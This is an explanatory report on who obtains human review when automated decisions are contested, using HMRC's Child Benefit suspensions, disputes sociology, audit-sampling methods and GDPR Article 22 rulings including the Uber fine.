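# Who gets human review when automated decisions are contested

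## Automated decisions, human review and the steps between them

Governments, banks, insurers and online platforms use software to decide who gets a payment, a loan or an account, and who loses one. An automated decision is a decision that software makes about a person with no human, or only nominal human, consideration of the case. It is an adverse decision if it goes against that person, such as a refusal, a debt notice or a suspension. Most organisations accept some kind of appeal, meaning any request that they reconsider, whether they call it a complaint, a dispute or a reconsideration. An appeal may lead to human review, in which someone with the information, time and authority to change the result takes a fresh look at the person's case. But it may not, and many people never appeal. Whether money, education, language or standing affects who gets human review depends on a series of steps,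 which are easiest to follow in a single case.

### A stopped Child Benefit payment

Cerys, a mother of three in Liverpool, took her family on a day trip to Amsterdam. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, later stopped her Child Benefit because it had no evidence that she had returned. She first thought HMRC's letter was a scam, The Independent reported. HMRC then asked for original bank statements, letters from her children's old and new schools, and records from her doctor to show that she had not been living in Amsterdam since February.

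Her trouble began with a data match of the kind described in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the public auditor. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, compared Child Benefit records with airline passenger data and sent HMRC the names of claimants who seemed to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks. Airlines submit that data before departure, so a parent who cancelled a trip could appear to have left. Someone who flew out and came home by ferry could appear to be still abroad. By October 2025 HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries based on these matches, and in every case it suspended payment before hearing from the family.

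HMRC told the auditors that this was not automated decision-making, because staff made each suspension by hand. The distinction matters legally, since some rights to human review apply only to "solely automated" decisions. But the staff's role was fairly nominal, because they had little to weigh. In a 2024 pilot, experienced officers first looked in payroll records for signs that the claimant still worked in Britain, and dropped 12% of the matches after finding such signs. HMRC had only temporary staff for the full rollout, judged the check too difficult for them, and moved it to the end of the process.

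Six steps lie between a wrong decision of this kind and its repair:

1. The decision carries a right to review.
2. The organisation tells the person.
3. The person appeals.
4. A human looks at the case.
5. The human corrects the error.
6. The correction takes effect.

Child Benefit claimants had a right to a review, called Mandatory Reconsideration, and could then appeal further. In the auditors' diagram of the process, though, this review is available only after HMRC has terminated the payments. A family whose payments had stopped but not been terminated could send evidence and wait, which already counts as an appeal in the broad sense.

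HMRC handled the notification badly. For trips to the European Economic Area, which includes the Netherlands, its letter ran to 14 pages and 73 questions, compared with 14 questions in the pilot. HMRC had not tested the form on anyone or asked its own customer service specialists about it. Cerys's suspicion cannot have been unusual, because HMRC's public statement, reproduced in Revenuebenefits' *HMRC Child Benefit checks*, included the assurance "These letters are not a scam."

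Claimants had a month to reply, and HMRC ended the payments of those who did not. HMRC sorts its closed cases into eligible and ineligible and does not count non-replies separately, so its figures do not distinguish a parent who had emigrated from one who threw the letter away.

When claimants did respond, staff read their evidence, and from the end of October a dedicated team could accept a claimant's word by telephone without documents. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee that about 23,700 cases had been closed as of 27 July 2026, and that about 14,400 of those claimants (61%) had been eligible all along. The auditors thought the telephone route had probably lowered the standard of proof and let some ineligible people through, so the 14,400 is not an exact count of wrong suspensions. HMRC also wrongly classed some eligible people as ineligible.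 The number it classed as ineligible fell from 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July, partly because reconsiderations were overturning cases it had already closed.

HMRC backdated the payments it restored, but it could not tell the auditors how long families had waited on average. It had settled 93% of the eligible cases by the end of December. At 2026–27 rates, a family with three children is owed £62.85 a week. By April 2026, HMRC had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

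### What counts as human review

Each part of the definition excludes something that organisations like to offer instead. The authority requirement, for example, separates two ways of challenging government decisions under Australian administrative law, which *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes as a model for challenging algorithmic ones. In a "merits review", an official or tribunal reconsiders the facts, the law and the policy and can make a fresh decision. In a "judicial review", a court can decide only whether the process was lawful, and must send the case back if it was not. Merits review therefore meets the definition, while judicial review can at most lead to a reconsideration that does.

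Explaining a decision is also different from reviewing it. HMRC told Cerys it had no evidence of a return journey, so she knew what she had to disprove, but the explanation did not change her payment. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government on its proposed ethics framework for AI. They found that the submissions treated explanation as a necessary step towards contesting a decision, to be followed by a route to review and the review itself. Some explanations assume the decision was correct. For example, computer scientists have built tools that list what an applicant could change to get a different result from a model. These tools are useful to someone who was assessed accurately, but of no use to someone whose file contains another person's debts.

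Sometimes a human approves decisions before they go out, as HMRC's temporary staff did. At that point the approver sees what the system supplies, but the person concerned has had no chance to say anything, and usually only that person can supply the missing fact, such as that they came home that night. Lyons and colleagues quote a submission in which two academics argued that a right to human review should apply even where a human made the final decision with AI assistance.

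The hardest case is a second automated check. Running the same program again on the same data will give the same answer, a worry Lyons and colleagues raise about algorithmic review, but a check against different data can give a different one. In October 2025 HMRC brought back a simplified payroll check, run by newly trained staff but closer to a database lookup than to a reading of anyone's case. By mid-November it had restored 5,327 payments, well over a third of all eligible claimants, without waiting for the families to prove anything. Those corrections are no less valuable because nobody deliberated over them, but they still aren't human review. The difference mattered for the self-employed, whom payroll records do not cover. Those who were eligible had to find their bank statements or get through on the telephone.

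### What "unequal" can mean

The plumber's disadvantage is easy to recognise but hard to measure. The obvious approach is to compare groups by appeal rate, the share of adverse decisions that people appeal, and organisations hold the data to do it. But appeal rates can also differ because one group received more wrong decisions. HMRC opened enquiries on 826 claimants in Northern Ireland, many of whom had flown out and come home across the land border from Ireland. According to Marks, 744 of them (90%) were eligible, compared with 61% for the whole exercise. Northern Irish claimants had more reason to appeal, so their appeal rate should have been higher. If it had been the same as everyone else's, the comparison would have hidden the fact that too few of them were appealing.

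A better comparison starts with people whose decisions were wrong. The correction rate is the share of all wrong adverse decisions, appealed or not, that human review corrects. Suppose eligible employees and eligible self-employed parents lose their benefit by mistake, and review restores it to most of the employees but only half of the self-employed parents. Review is then unequal in the way that matters most, because people mainly want it to correct errors. The correction rate also reflects failures at any of the six steps, whether the person didn't understand the letter or the reviewer didn't read the reply. It should therefore be the main standard for judging an appeals system.

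It has a serious practical weakness because nobody keeps a list of wrong decisions that went unchallenged. It also gives no weight to people who were correctly refused. Some of the submissions that Lyons and colleagues studied treat the ability to contest a decision as valuable in itself and part of democratic life, and one says that everyone has a right to have a person make the final decision. On that view, a claimant who was correctly refused without a hearing has still missed something of value, and unequal numbers of appeals are wrong in themselves. An auditor can see the use of publishing both figures without deciding whether that view is right.

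Correction rates do not measure the speed or quality of review. A payment restored in a week counts the same as one restored in five months, though the longer wait makes it harder for a household without savings to pay the rent. The evidence people need to win can also differ greatly. Before the telephone route opened, an HMRC claimant had to produce travel tickets, bank statements, a school letter and a doctor's letter; afterwards a call could be enough. Where correction rates are equal or nearly so, the remaining inequality will be in speed and quality.

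### Naming, blaming, claiming

People dropped out between an injury and a complaint long before software was involved. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, gave sociologists of law a vocabulary for the steps between the two. The first is naming, when a person perceives that an experience has been injurious. Their example is shipyard workers who assumed that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath, until they came to see the condition as a disease, asbestosis. The next is blaming, when the person holds somebody else at fault and believes that something could be done about it, which turns the injury into a grievance. Claiming is voicing the grievance to whoever is responsible and asking for a remedy. A dispute exists only when the other side rejects the claim, in whole or in part, and delay that the claimant takes for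 resistance counts as rejection.

They held that most of the losses come early, before any institution has a file to count. HMRC's experience fits this. The department told the auditors that its overall number of Child Benefit complaints had not increased in the autumn of 2025, when it was suspending payments to thousands of eligible families. But calls to the helpline rose from 141 in the second week of September to 3,205 in the last week of October.

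A stopped payment is easy to name as an injury because the money is missing, but blaming someone else for it is harder. Felstiner and colleagues drew on psychological research to argue that people who blame themselves are less likely to see an experience as injurious or to voice a grievance about it. A parent who reads that there is no trace of her return may well assume that she forgot to fill something in. Felstiner and colleagues also cited evidence that better-off consumers were more dissatisfied with their purchases, and suggested that this was because they expected more, not because they had bought worse goods. A group that complains a lot may therefore have been treated no worse than one that complains little.

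They also offered a method for studying what helps people notice harm. Suppose 30% of a population exposed to radiation will develop cancer, and only 10% know that they are ill. If schooling has no effect on who gets cancer, but those who know they are ill have had more schooling than the others who are ill, then schooling helps people notice. Like a correction rate, the comparison starts with everyone who has been harmed. They recognized that asking people about their symptoms changes what they perceive, so a researcher who interviews claimants about decisions they never appealed may prompt some of them to appeal.

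They also suspected, though they had no data to prove it, that making the final stages easier could widen the gap it was meant to close. Waiving fees or simplifying a hearing helps people who have already named, blamed and claimed, so it could favour people with more education and money if those decided who got that far. This is a reason to look more closely at improvements like HMRC's telephone team, which helped parents who knew that the letter was genuine and the decision wrong, but not those who had thrown the letter away. The payroll check reached some parents in each group.

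### One-shotters and repeat players

People who do make a claim usually face an opponent that has handled thousands of them. Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), an essay he called speculative, divides parties to litigation into "one-shotters", who litigate rarely, and "repeat players", who litigate all the time, with most real parties somewhere between the two. A repeat player in the full sense expects many similar cases, has little at stake in any one of them and can plan for the long run. A one-shotter's claim is either very large for the person making it or too small to be worth the cost of enforcing. A few months of Child Benefit is arguably both, because it is a lot of money for the household but far too little to justify a lawyer's fee.

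Several of the nine advantages that Galanter listed apply almost unchanged to an appeals desk. The repeat player drafts the documents, as HMRC did when it wrote the 73 questions and decided what would count as an answer. It has specialists, low start-up costs for each new case, and familiarity with the officials. It can take risks over a long run of cases, while an individual with only one case has to play safe. It can also "play for rules", settling the cases likely to set an unwelcome precedent and fighting the ones it expects to win, so that over time the law comes to favour it. The equivalent for an automated system would be to leave the software unchanged and reverse the decision for each person who complains effectively, who then has little reason to care about the next person.

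HMRC changed its process within two to four weeks of the trouble emerging, which counts somewhat against the gloomier reading. But the pressure came from thousands of calls, the newspapers and a parliamentary committee, not from any single claimant's appeal.

As evidence, Galanter cited a study of 7,900 civil cases in three American cities. Businesses and government bodies made up nearly six in ten plaintiffs, and they won more often and lost less often than individuals who sued. This is suggestive at best, since a lender with a signed contract may win because it has the better case. Galanter also did not equate repeat players with the rich. A habitual drunk whom the police arrest every month is a repeat player with none of the advantages, and a wealthy man on trial for the first time is a one-shotter. One-shotters who won could still struggle to enforce the judgment, which is the sixth step.

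He knew that some people use the law better than others. Research on injury claims had found that clients who pressed their lawyers, gathered information and sought second opinions got better results, and these clients tended to have higher social status. But he thought personal skill made only a marginal difference within a structure that already favoured one side. If he was right, teaching people to write better appeals will do less for equality than changing which cases need an appeal.

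## Measuring who gets human review

An auditor can test Galanter's view on a particular appeals desk by finding out at what stage wrong decisions drop out of the process before being corrected, and whom those decisions affect. Organisations already hold most of the records needed, but these mainly cover people who appealed, and the test depends mostly on information about people who didn't.

### Breaking the correction rate into steps

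Each of the six steps between a wrong decision and its repair has a probability, and the correction rate is their product:

correction rate = P(has a right to review) × P(knows about it) × P(appeals) × P(a human looks) × P(the human corrects the error) × P(the correction takes effect)

Each probability covers only people whose decision was wrong and who got past the earlier steps. The product is therefore exact, and the auditor need not assume that the steps are independent. But an organisation logs appeals from everyone it refused, rightly or wrongly. People with a good case may appeal more readily than others, so the auditor cannot simply use the overall appeal rate as the third term.

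The second term concerns what people know, not whether the organisation sent them a letter.

| Step | Where the auditor looks | What that source misses |
|---|---|---|
| Right to review | Decision log, with the rule that applied to each case | Actions that nobody logs as decisions, such as suspensions |
| Knows about it | Survey of people with adverse decisions | People who do not answer surveys |
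| Appeals | Appeals log, joined to the decision log by case number | Calls and letters that staff never logged as appeals |
| A human looks | Reviewer assignments and time spent on each case | How much of the file the reviewer read |
| The human corrects the error | Outcome codes | Whether a reversal was deserved or a gesture of goodwill |
| The correction takes effect | Payment ledger or account status | Rent arrears and other losses in the meantime |

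The survey is the one item that an organisation is unlikely to have already. Lyons and colleagues cite a researcher who surveyed 519 social media users about moderation. Many of the 230 who had appealed reported difficulties, including missing instructions and unanswered appeals. An auditor should choose respondents at random from the decision log, because volunteers will mostly be people who noticed that something had gone wrong.

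Payment, the last step, is easy to overlook. In *Workers Denied*, a guide to American data on refused unemployment benefits, O'Rourke (2025) explains that claimants who appeal must keep filing weekly claims while they wait. Those who don't know this can win and still receive nothing for the weeks they missed. In Georgia, the agency could not pay benefits for more than a quarter of the improper refusals that a 2023 audit found, probably because state rules had made the decisions final.

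### A worked example

In this invented example, two groups each receive 10,000 adverse decisions, of which 1,000 are wrong. Everyone has a right to review and every correction takes effect, so four steps remain.

| Step | Group A | Group B | B's corrections if only this step matched A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know they can appeal | 80% | 50% | 67 |
| Appeal, if they know | 40% | 20% | 84 |
| Appeal reaches a human | 90% | 70% | 54 |
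| Human corrects the error | 75% | 60% | 53 |
| **Errors corrected, out of 1,000** | **216** | **42** | |

Review corrects 21.6% of the errors in group A and 4.2% in group B, a fivefold gap, although A's advantage is no more than twofold at any one step. The advantages multiply across the steps (1.6 × 2 × 1.29 × 1.25 ≈ 5.1), so fixing any one step would not close the gap. Doubling the share of B's members who appeal might take a great deal of outreach, and it would still bring B to only 84 corrections, well under half of A's total.

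The value of fixing one step also depends on how well the other steps work. Raising B's filing share from 20% to 40% currently adds 42 corrections, but it would add 108 if B already matched A at every other step. An organisation that tests a better appeal form while half its users don't know they can appeal will therefore underestimate the form's value.

### What the appeals log hides

An organisation that looked only at its appeals log might see no inequality in this example, because the log also contains appeals against correct decisions. Each group received 9,000 correct decisions. Suppose that group A appeals 32% of them, the same share as for wrong decisions, and group B appeals 7.8%. Suppose too that appeals reach a human as often as before, and that reviewers never reverse a correct decision. Group A then files 3,200 appeals in total. Reviewers decide 2,880 of these and reverse the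 original decision in 216. Group B files 800, of which reviewers decide 560 and reverse the original decision in 42. The reversal rate among decided appeals is 7.5% in both groups.

A manager could report in good faith that review treats the two groups alike. The 7.5% reversal rate also differs from the error rate, which is 10%. If people had appealed only when they were sure of winning, the reversal rate could have been 75% with the same number of errors.

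The choice of denominator also affects the comparison. If we divide reversals by appeals filed instead of appeals decided, a gap appears, with 6.8% for group A and 5.3% for group B, because more of B's appeals never reached anyone. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) shows that platforms' own figures on appeals in the European Union include a category for appeals that never led to a decision, for example because the user withdrew. An auditor should ask which group's appeals end up in that category.

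Raw counts of appeals also mislead because they depend on how often people have occasion to appeal, as well as how willing they are to do so. *School Choice with Appeals* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants competed for school places under one of two allocation rules, deferred acceptance or immediate acceptance, and could appeal the result. They filed six or seven appeals over ten rounds under deferred acceptance and about four under immediate acceptance, but deferred acceptance gave them more occasions to appeal. Under one version of the appeal stage, participants with grounds to appeal did so in 67% of rounds under deferred acceptance and 82% under immediate acceptance.

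*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, points out that the number of reversals is a minimum for the number of errors, because a platform that grants an appeal admits that the removal was wrong. In its hypothetical example, a platform removes a million posts, sets itself a limit of 3% wrong removals, and reverses 47,000 removals on appeal. The platform has missed its target unless more than 36% of those reversals were undeserved. Reaching this conclusion doesn't require knowing who appealed or why. If few people appeal, the minimum falls further below the true number of errors, but it cannot exceed that number.

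The count should include only reversals of the decisions being measured, so dividing this quarter's reversals by this quarter's decisions doesn't work, because some of the reversals concern earlier decisions. The count should also exclude posts that the platform restored in bulk after a software fault. As Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge, the check gives less protection to people who appeal less. Suppose the organisation in the worked example had promised an error rate below 2%. Group A's 216 reversals in 10,000 decisions would show that the organisation had broken its promise, but Group B's 42 would not, even though its decisions were wrong just as often. The organisation could also avoid failing the check by granting fewer appeals.

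Group B's low appeal rate, 8% against 32%, may have an innocent explanation. Its members may lose less when the organisation refuses them, or more of their refusals may be correct. The auditor can control for the size of the loss by comparing people who lost similar amounts through the same kind of decision, although £60 a week matters more to some households than to others. Someone has to check the decisions to find out whether more of Group B's refusals are correct.

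A high reversal rate can be a sign of poor access. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) examined appeals against property tax valuations in Cook County, Illinois, comparing homes of the same class in the same township and year. Owners in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents appealed less often, but those who appealed won more often. Liu suggests that they appealed when the overvaluation was obvious. If so, smaller overvaluations in these neighbourhoods went unchallenged. But Liu had no measure of overvaluation among owners who did not appeal, and presents the pattern only as a description.

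Court records are even more selective. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) classifies the barriers that stop people contesting algorithmic decisions, but cautions that its breakdown reflects which disputes lead to litigation. People with nowhere to complain may rarely appear in court records.

Finally, one group may receive more wrong decisions before any review, as Child Benefit claimants in Northern Ireland did. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial programs that filter hate speech and found that they rely heavily on words naming particular groups. They tend to flag harmless posts in dialect, replies to hate speech, and plain descriptions containing words such as "Muslims" or "Gays". If 2,000 of group B's decisions were wrong instead of 1,000, and the steps stayed the same, review would correct 84 of them. The correction rate would still be 4.2%, but uncorrected errors would double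 from 958 to 1,916. The auditor should therefore publish uncorrected errors per 10,000 decisions beside the correction rate.

### Re-deciding a random sample

To learn how many of the people who stayed silent had a good case, the auditor draws a random sample of unappealed decisions and asks careful reviewers to decide each one again. (Random selection can also determine which cases scarce reviewers see in daily business, but here it serves only to measure.) A smaller sample of failed and lapsed appeals covers the errors that people did challenge, without success. Then:

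correction rate = errors corrected ÷ (errors corrected + errors nobody appealed + errors that survived an appeal)

For group A that is 216 ÷ (216 + 680 + 104), and for group B 42 ÷ (42 + 900 + 58).

The error rate in the sample can hide a difference between groups. In the example, about 10% of unappealed decisions are wrong in both groups, so the groups look equal. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a study of how to check the answers of language models, gives an identity that explains why. The error rate among unreviewed cases equals the overall error rate, multiplied by the share of errors that escape review and divided by the share of cases that escape it. Humans reviewed 7% of group B's errors and 5.6% of its cases, so the error rate among the remaining cases was close to the overall rate. To see the difference between the groups, the auditor has to multiply the sampled rate by the number of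 unappealed decisions. Because the error rate among unreviewed cases also depends on the overall error rate, it is unsafe to use it to compare review systems when the groups had different error rates at the start.

The United States has audited refused unemployment claims in roughly this way for more than twenty years. Under the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025), states draw random samples every week, totaling 150 refusals a year for each of three reasons: past earnings, why the job ended, and continuing conditions such as looking for work. Investigators who had no part in the original decision then check it. Nationally, they found 11.3% of refusals over past earnings, 11.1% of those over why the job ended, and 12.9% of those over continuing conditions improper in 2023, according to O'Rourke.

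The investigators read the file, but they also interview people and collect new facts. This is essential because normal procedures could not have detected the error in 45% of the improper refusals over earnings. A reviewer with only HMRC's travel data would also have confirmed Cerys's suspension. Agarwal and colleagues call a removal wrong only if the original evidence shows it, and they treat an appeal with new evidence as a new decision. That definition suits a deleted post, which the second reviewer can read, but under it most of the errors in Child Benefit would not count as errors.

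Because the American sample includes refusals whether or not the claimant appealed, it comes close to measuring a correction rate directly. By the time the investigations ended, state agencies had resolved 13% of the improper refusals over earnings, 10% of those over continuing conditions, and 2% of those over the end of a job. These figures are early, since states are supposed to finish most investigations within 90 days and some appeals take longer. They may also include errors that an agency found without an appeal. Even so, they suggest most improper refusals were still in place some months later.

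How many cases does an auditor need? For a simple random sample, the usual approximation is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m²

where p is the expected error rate and m the margin of error at 95% confidence. With errors near 10% and a margin of two percentage points, n is about 865 for each group. At an hour a case, two groups would occupy one reviewer for about a year. The American samples are much smaller and correspondingly vague. In the department's specimen report for an unnamed state, 128 refusals over earnings give an improper rate of 11.55%, plus or minus 5.95 points.

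A small sample can reveal a large gap in access, because the auditor counts corrections from complete records and has to estimate only the uncorrected errors. In the worked example, sampling 150 unappealed decisions from each group would typically give a correction rate between 16% and 32% for A and between 3% and 8% for B, assuming the errors among failed appeals are known. Showing that one group receives more wrong decisions takes a larger sample. The auditor needs nearly 1,800 cases from each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 13%.

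Small groups need to be oversampled. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) used a blinded human audit to check software's labelling of 19,405 publications. The audit sampled 1,000 of them in proportion to the two databases they came from and weighted the results to represent the whole. Proportional sampling works well for one overall figure, but a group that accounts for 5% of decisions would supply only 50 of 1,000 cases, and its error rate would be uncertain by about eight percentage points either way. Drawing equal samples from each group avoids this, and the results can be weighted afterwards to give the overall figure.

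The choice of reviewers matters as much as their number. Agarwal and colleagues stress that if reviewers misread the rules in the same way as the software and the appeals staff, all three will agree and the audit will miss the error. They also describe a natural experiment at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which sent a random 5–10% of draft opinions for quality review. The review had no appreciable effect on how often those cases came back after a further appeal. At least some of the auditor's reviewers should therefore come from outside the organisation. The reviewers should not know the original result, so the sample should include some approvals. Otherwise they can infer that every case was a refusal.

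The same reviewers can re-decide some successful appeals to find out how many should have failed. Otherwise a lenient route such as HMRC's telephone line would inflate the correction rate. Because interviews can prompt appeals, the auditor should count only appeals that people filed before their interview. The organisation should correct any errors the audit finds, but leave those corrections out of the correction rate.

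### Finding out who belongs to which group

Data protection law makes it easier to study money, education and language than ethnicity or disability. In the European Union and Britain, data on money, education and language are ordinary personal data. An organisation can use them for an audit if it has a lawful basis, tells people what it is doing and collects no more than it needs. Ethnic origin and health are "special category" data, which it can use only if it also meets a further condition, such as explicit consent or statistical research with safeguards. British law has another condition for monitoring equality of treatment, but it does not cover using the data to make decisions about the individual. American lenders face tighter limits. For most consumer credit other than mortgages, the federal Regulation B generally bars them from asking applicants about race unless they are testing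 their own compliance.

The audit interview is a natural place to ask these questions because it involves a few hundred people instead of every customer, answering can be voluntary, and the auditor can keep the answers from the staff who decide cases. Some people will decline, and if people who distrust the organisation decline more often, the audit will understate the gap.

When auditors cannot ask people directly, they use proxies. A postcode describes an area, so a low appeal rate in a poor district may come from its better-off residents. Postcodes are still useful for deciding where to send advisers. A language setting identifies people who chose another language but misses those who keep the default and struggle with it, and they may be the ones who misread the notice. Account type lets auditors check directly whether paying customers get faster or better review, but it is a weak guide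 to income, since a small trader may pay for a business account that a wealthy private user does without.

Two proxies for the same characteristic can also produce quite different results. Liu mainly used the share of Black and Hispanic residents in a neighbourhood, reasoning that in a segregated city valuation errors depend more on location than on the owner. As a check, Liu estimated from owners' names how likely they were to belong to a minority. Among homes of equal price in 2020, the statistical link between race and assessment level was about four times as strong with the neighbourhood measure as with the names. Wrong guesses from names would weaken the name-based link, but so would a valuation system that used location and ignored the owner. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, and the two samples of homes were not identical.

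Recent American data cover both who appeals and which decisions were wrong, but in separate datasets. Liu's 3.7 million property records showed which neighbourhoods appealed, but not which of the owners who didn't appeal had grounds to. The unemployment audit identifies improper refusals whether or not anyone appealed, but the 2024 tables listed in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Performance Management* break them down by cause, responsibility and earlier agency action, not by claimants' language, income or ethnicity. The audit's investigators already interview claimants, and a few more questions would let the department calculate correction rates by group, though a state with only 150 refusals of each type would have to pool several years of them.

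## Checking who is entitled to a human under data protection law

An American who loses an unemployment claim can appeal because a statute allows it. Drivers whose app accounts stop working and customers whom a phone company turns down often have no such statute. In the European Union, they may have a claim under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main EU law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. For these people, Article 22 largely determines the first term in the correction rate, the probability that a wrong decision carries a right to review.

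### A ban, and a right to ask

Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22(2) allows an organisation to make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the organisation relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) entitles the person to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

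The article therefore involves humans at two different points, as Lazcoz and de Hert point out in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (2022). One human must take part before the decision takes effect for it to be lawful, while another steps in afterwards, but only on request. They borrow examples from a European Commission white paper, in which only a human may refuse social security benefits, while software may refuse a credit card application as long as a human can review the refusal later. The benefits claimant gets human involvement without asking for it, but the credit card applicant has to know about the later review and request it.

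Lawyers long disagreed over whether Article 22(1) bans these decisions or merely lets people object to them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that it is a ban, according to *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026). An organisation now has to justify the automation whether or not anyone complains. Mike adds that the other reading would have put the burden on the people least equipped to handle it.

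### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA, Germany's major credit bureau, gave a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender then refused the loan. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA outlined its method but would not disclose the factors or their weights. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would have owed the applicant no explanation, even though it could explain the score and the lender could not.

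The judgment brought credit bureaus as well as lenders within Article 22, as Rijo notes in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026). Mike reads the judgment more widely, as covering any automated assessment that significantly shapes what happens next. On that reading, Article 22 could well cover the airline data match in the Child Benefit case, since HMRC suspended payment in every enquiry it opened. However, British courts need not follow EU rulings made since Brexit. Article 22 can also apply to simple software. In 2019 Finland's data protection ombudsman applied it to Svea Ekonomi, a lender that automatically excluded credit applicants because of their age.

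Applicants may still fall outside the article if their lender gives the score only moderate weight alongside other evidence, such as payslips. They cannot easily find out how much the score counted.

### The human who takes a case outside the law

The word "solely" probably excludes far more people. If an employee weighs the case before the decision goes out, Article 22 does not apply, and the person has no right under it to have someone else review the decision. In January 2021 Spain's regulator fined CaixaBank €6 million over transparency and consent, but accepted that the bank's profiling of customers fell outside the article because staff used their own judgement when they granted credit and set prices. It reached the same conclusion in 2022 about the dating app Grindr, whose employees looked at automated signals before removing content or blocking accounts.

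A human was involved in the decision about a CaixaBank customer but did not have to listen to her. Article 22(3) would have let her state her case and contest the result. Reviewers usually learn of missing facts, such as Cerys's return from Amsterdam, in this way.

Token approval by a person is not supposed to count as human involvement. Portugal's regulator applied that principle in 2021 to a university that planned to monitor exams by webcam and use software to give each student a fraud score. Professors would have made the final decisions, but the university had given them no criteria for interpreting the scores. The regulator therefore expected professors to generally confirm the software's results, and treated the process as automated.

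The person affected usually cannot tell which kind of approval she got. Lazcoz and de Hert observe that people have no individual right to be told about the human in the loop or to have access to that human. On the analysis that Mike adopts, the organisation bears the burden of proving that someone really intervened. In practice, it has to produce that proof only after somebody brings a case.

Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 300 by software alone and 700 after a clerk has glanced at a screen. If the lender classes only the 300 as automated, only 30% of the people it wronged will get a letter offering human intervention, though the law may cover all of them. An auditor who accepts that classification would set the first term at 0.3 and miss that the lender itself excluded the other 700. The auditor should calculate the term twice, once from the letters and once from what the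 clerks did.

### Effects that count, and exceptions without a human

Refusing a social benefit or cancelling a contract has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives refusing an online credit application and recruiting without human intervention as examples of "similarly" significant effects. Mike proposes that missing out on a single transaction is not enough, but that a change in someone's standing within a system, such as a fraud flag or a lower ranking, can be. On this view, a courier has no claim when an app offers one delivery to somebody else, but may have a claim if the app has ranked her lower for months. Mike also argues that a series of small automated steps can together count as significant. To prove that, a courier would need records of deliveries the app never showed her.

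Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people a right to human intervention in automated decisions based on contract or consent. For decisions authorised by law, the GDPR requires only "suitable measures". Lazcoz and de Hert note that it does not specify what these are, and that member states have taken different approaches. Someone whose government has legislated to automate benefit refusals may therefore have a weaker claim to human intervention under the GDPR than someone who applied for a store card. Benefits law usually provides its own appeal, so the gap matters most where that appeal is slow or narrow, as it was for families whose Child Benefit HMRC had suspended but not terminated.

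Article 22(3) also applies only if the organisation was allowed to automate the decision. If no exception applies, the organisation should not have automated it, and the person's remedy is a complaint to a regulator or a lawsuit, both much slower than a call to a reviewer. Some organisations claim an exception but omit the required safeguards. Italy's regulator fined the food delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021, partly for relying on its contracts with riders without putting those safeguards in place.

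### Getting the reasons

It is hard to contest a score without knowing what went into it. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically rated the customer a poor risk. The dispute over the agency's explanation reached the Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2025 that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, in a form the customer could understand. The agency may be able to meet this requirement by saying how different data would have changed the result, but not by just handing over a formula. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

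Such an explanation can help someone whose file contains another person's debts, because it shows which entry to dispute. Sweden's regulator had earlier fined the bank Klarna because its privacy notice listed the types of data it used but not the circumstances that always led to a refusal. Mike reads both cases as requiring information people can act on. A general notice reaches everyone, whereas the customer in Austria had to request an explanation and then fight for it with €10 a month at stake. In Galanter's terms, the claim was too small to be worth enforcing, and hardly anyone would have pursued it, but everyone with a credit score now benefits from the ruling.

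### The Uber drivers

Regulators can also enforce the ban in Article 22(1) directly. The largest example concerns Uber, whose software monitored drivers' behaviour and customers' reviews between 2018 and 2022. The software automatically suspended drivers who were flagged for suspected fraud or whose ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. In France, 171 drivers who had lost their income went to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which took their complaints to the French data protection authority. The case passed to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

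In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making fully automated decisions and for not telling drivers enough about them. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has stopped the violations but appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Rijo calculates in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, a little under half the legal maximum. The same drivers' complaints had already led to Dutch fines of €10 million and €290 million on other grounds.

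Uber called the fine disproportionate. Its spokesperson told Reuters that the company took drivers' rights seriously, as Gore-Langton reports in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026). Uber said that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions, and that it no longer deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone. That last assurance doesn't cover temporary suspensions, which also stop a driver's income, so an auditor would want to see in Uber's records how often a human reviews them before they take effect.

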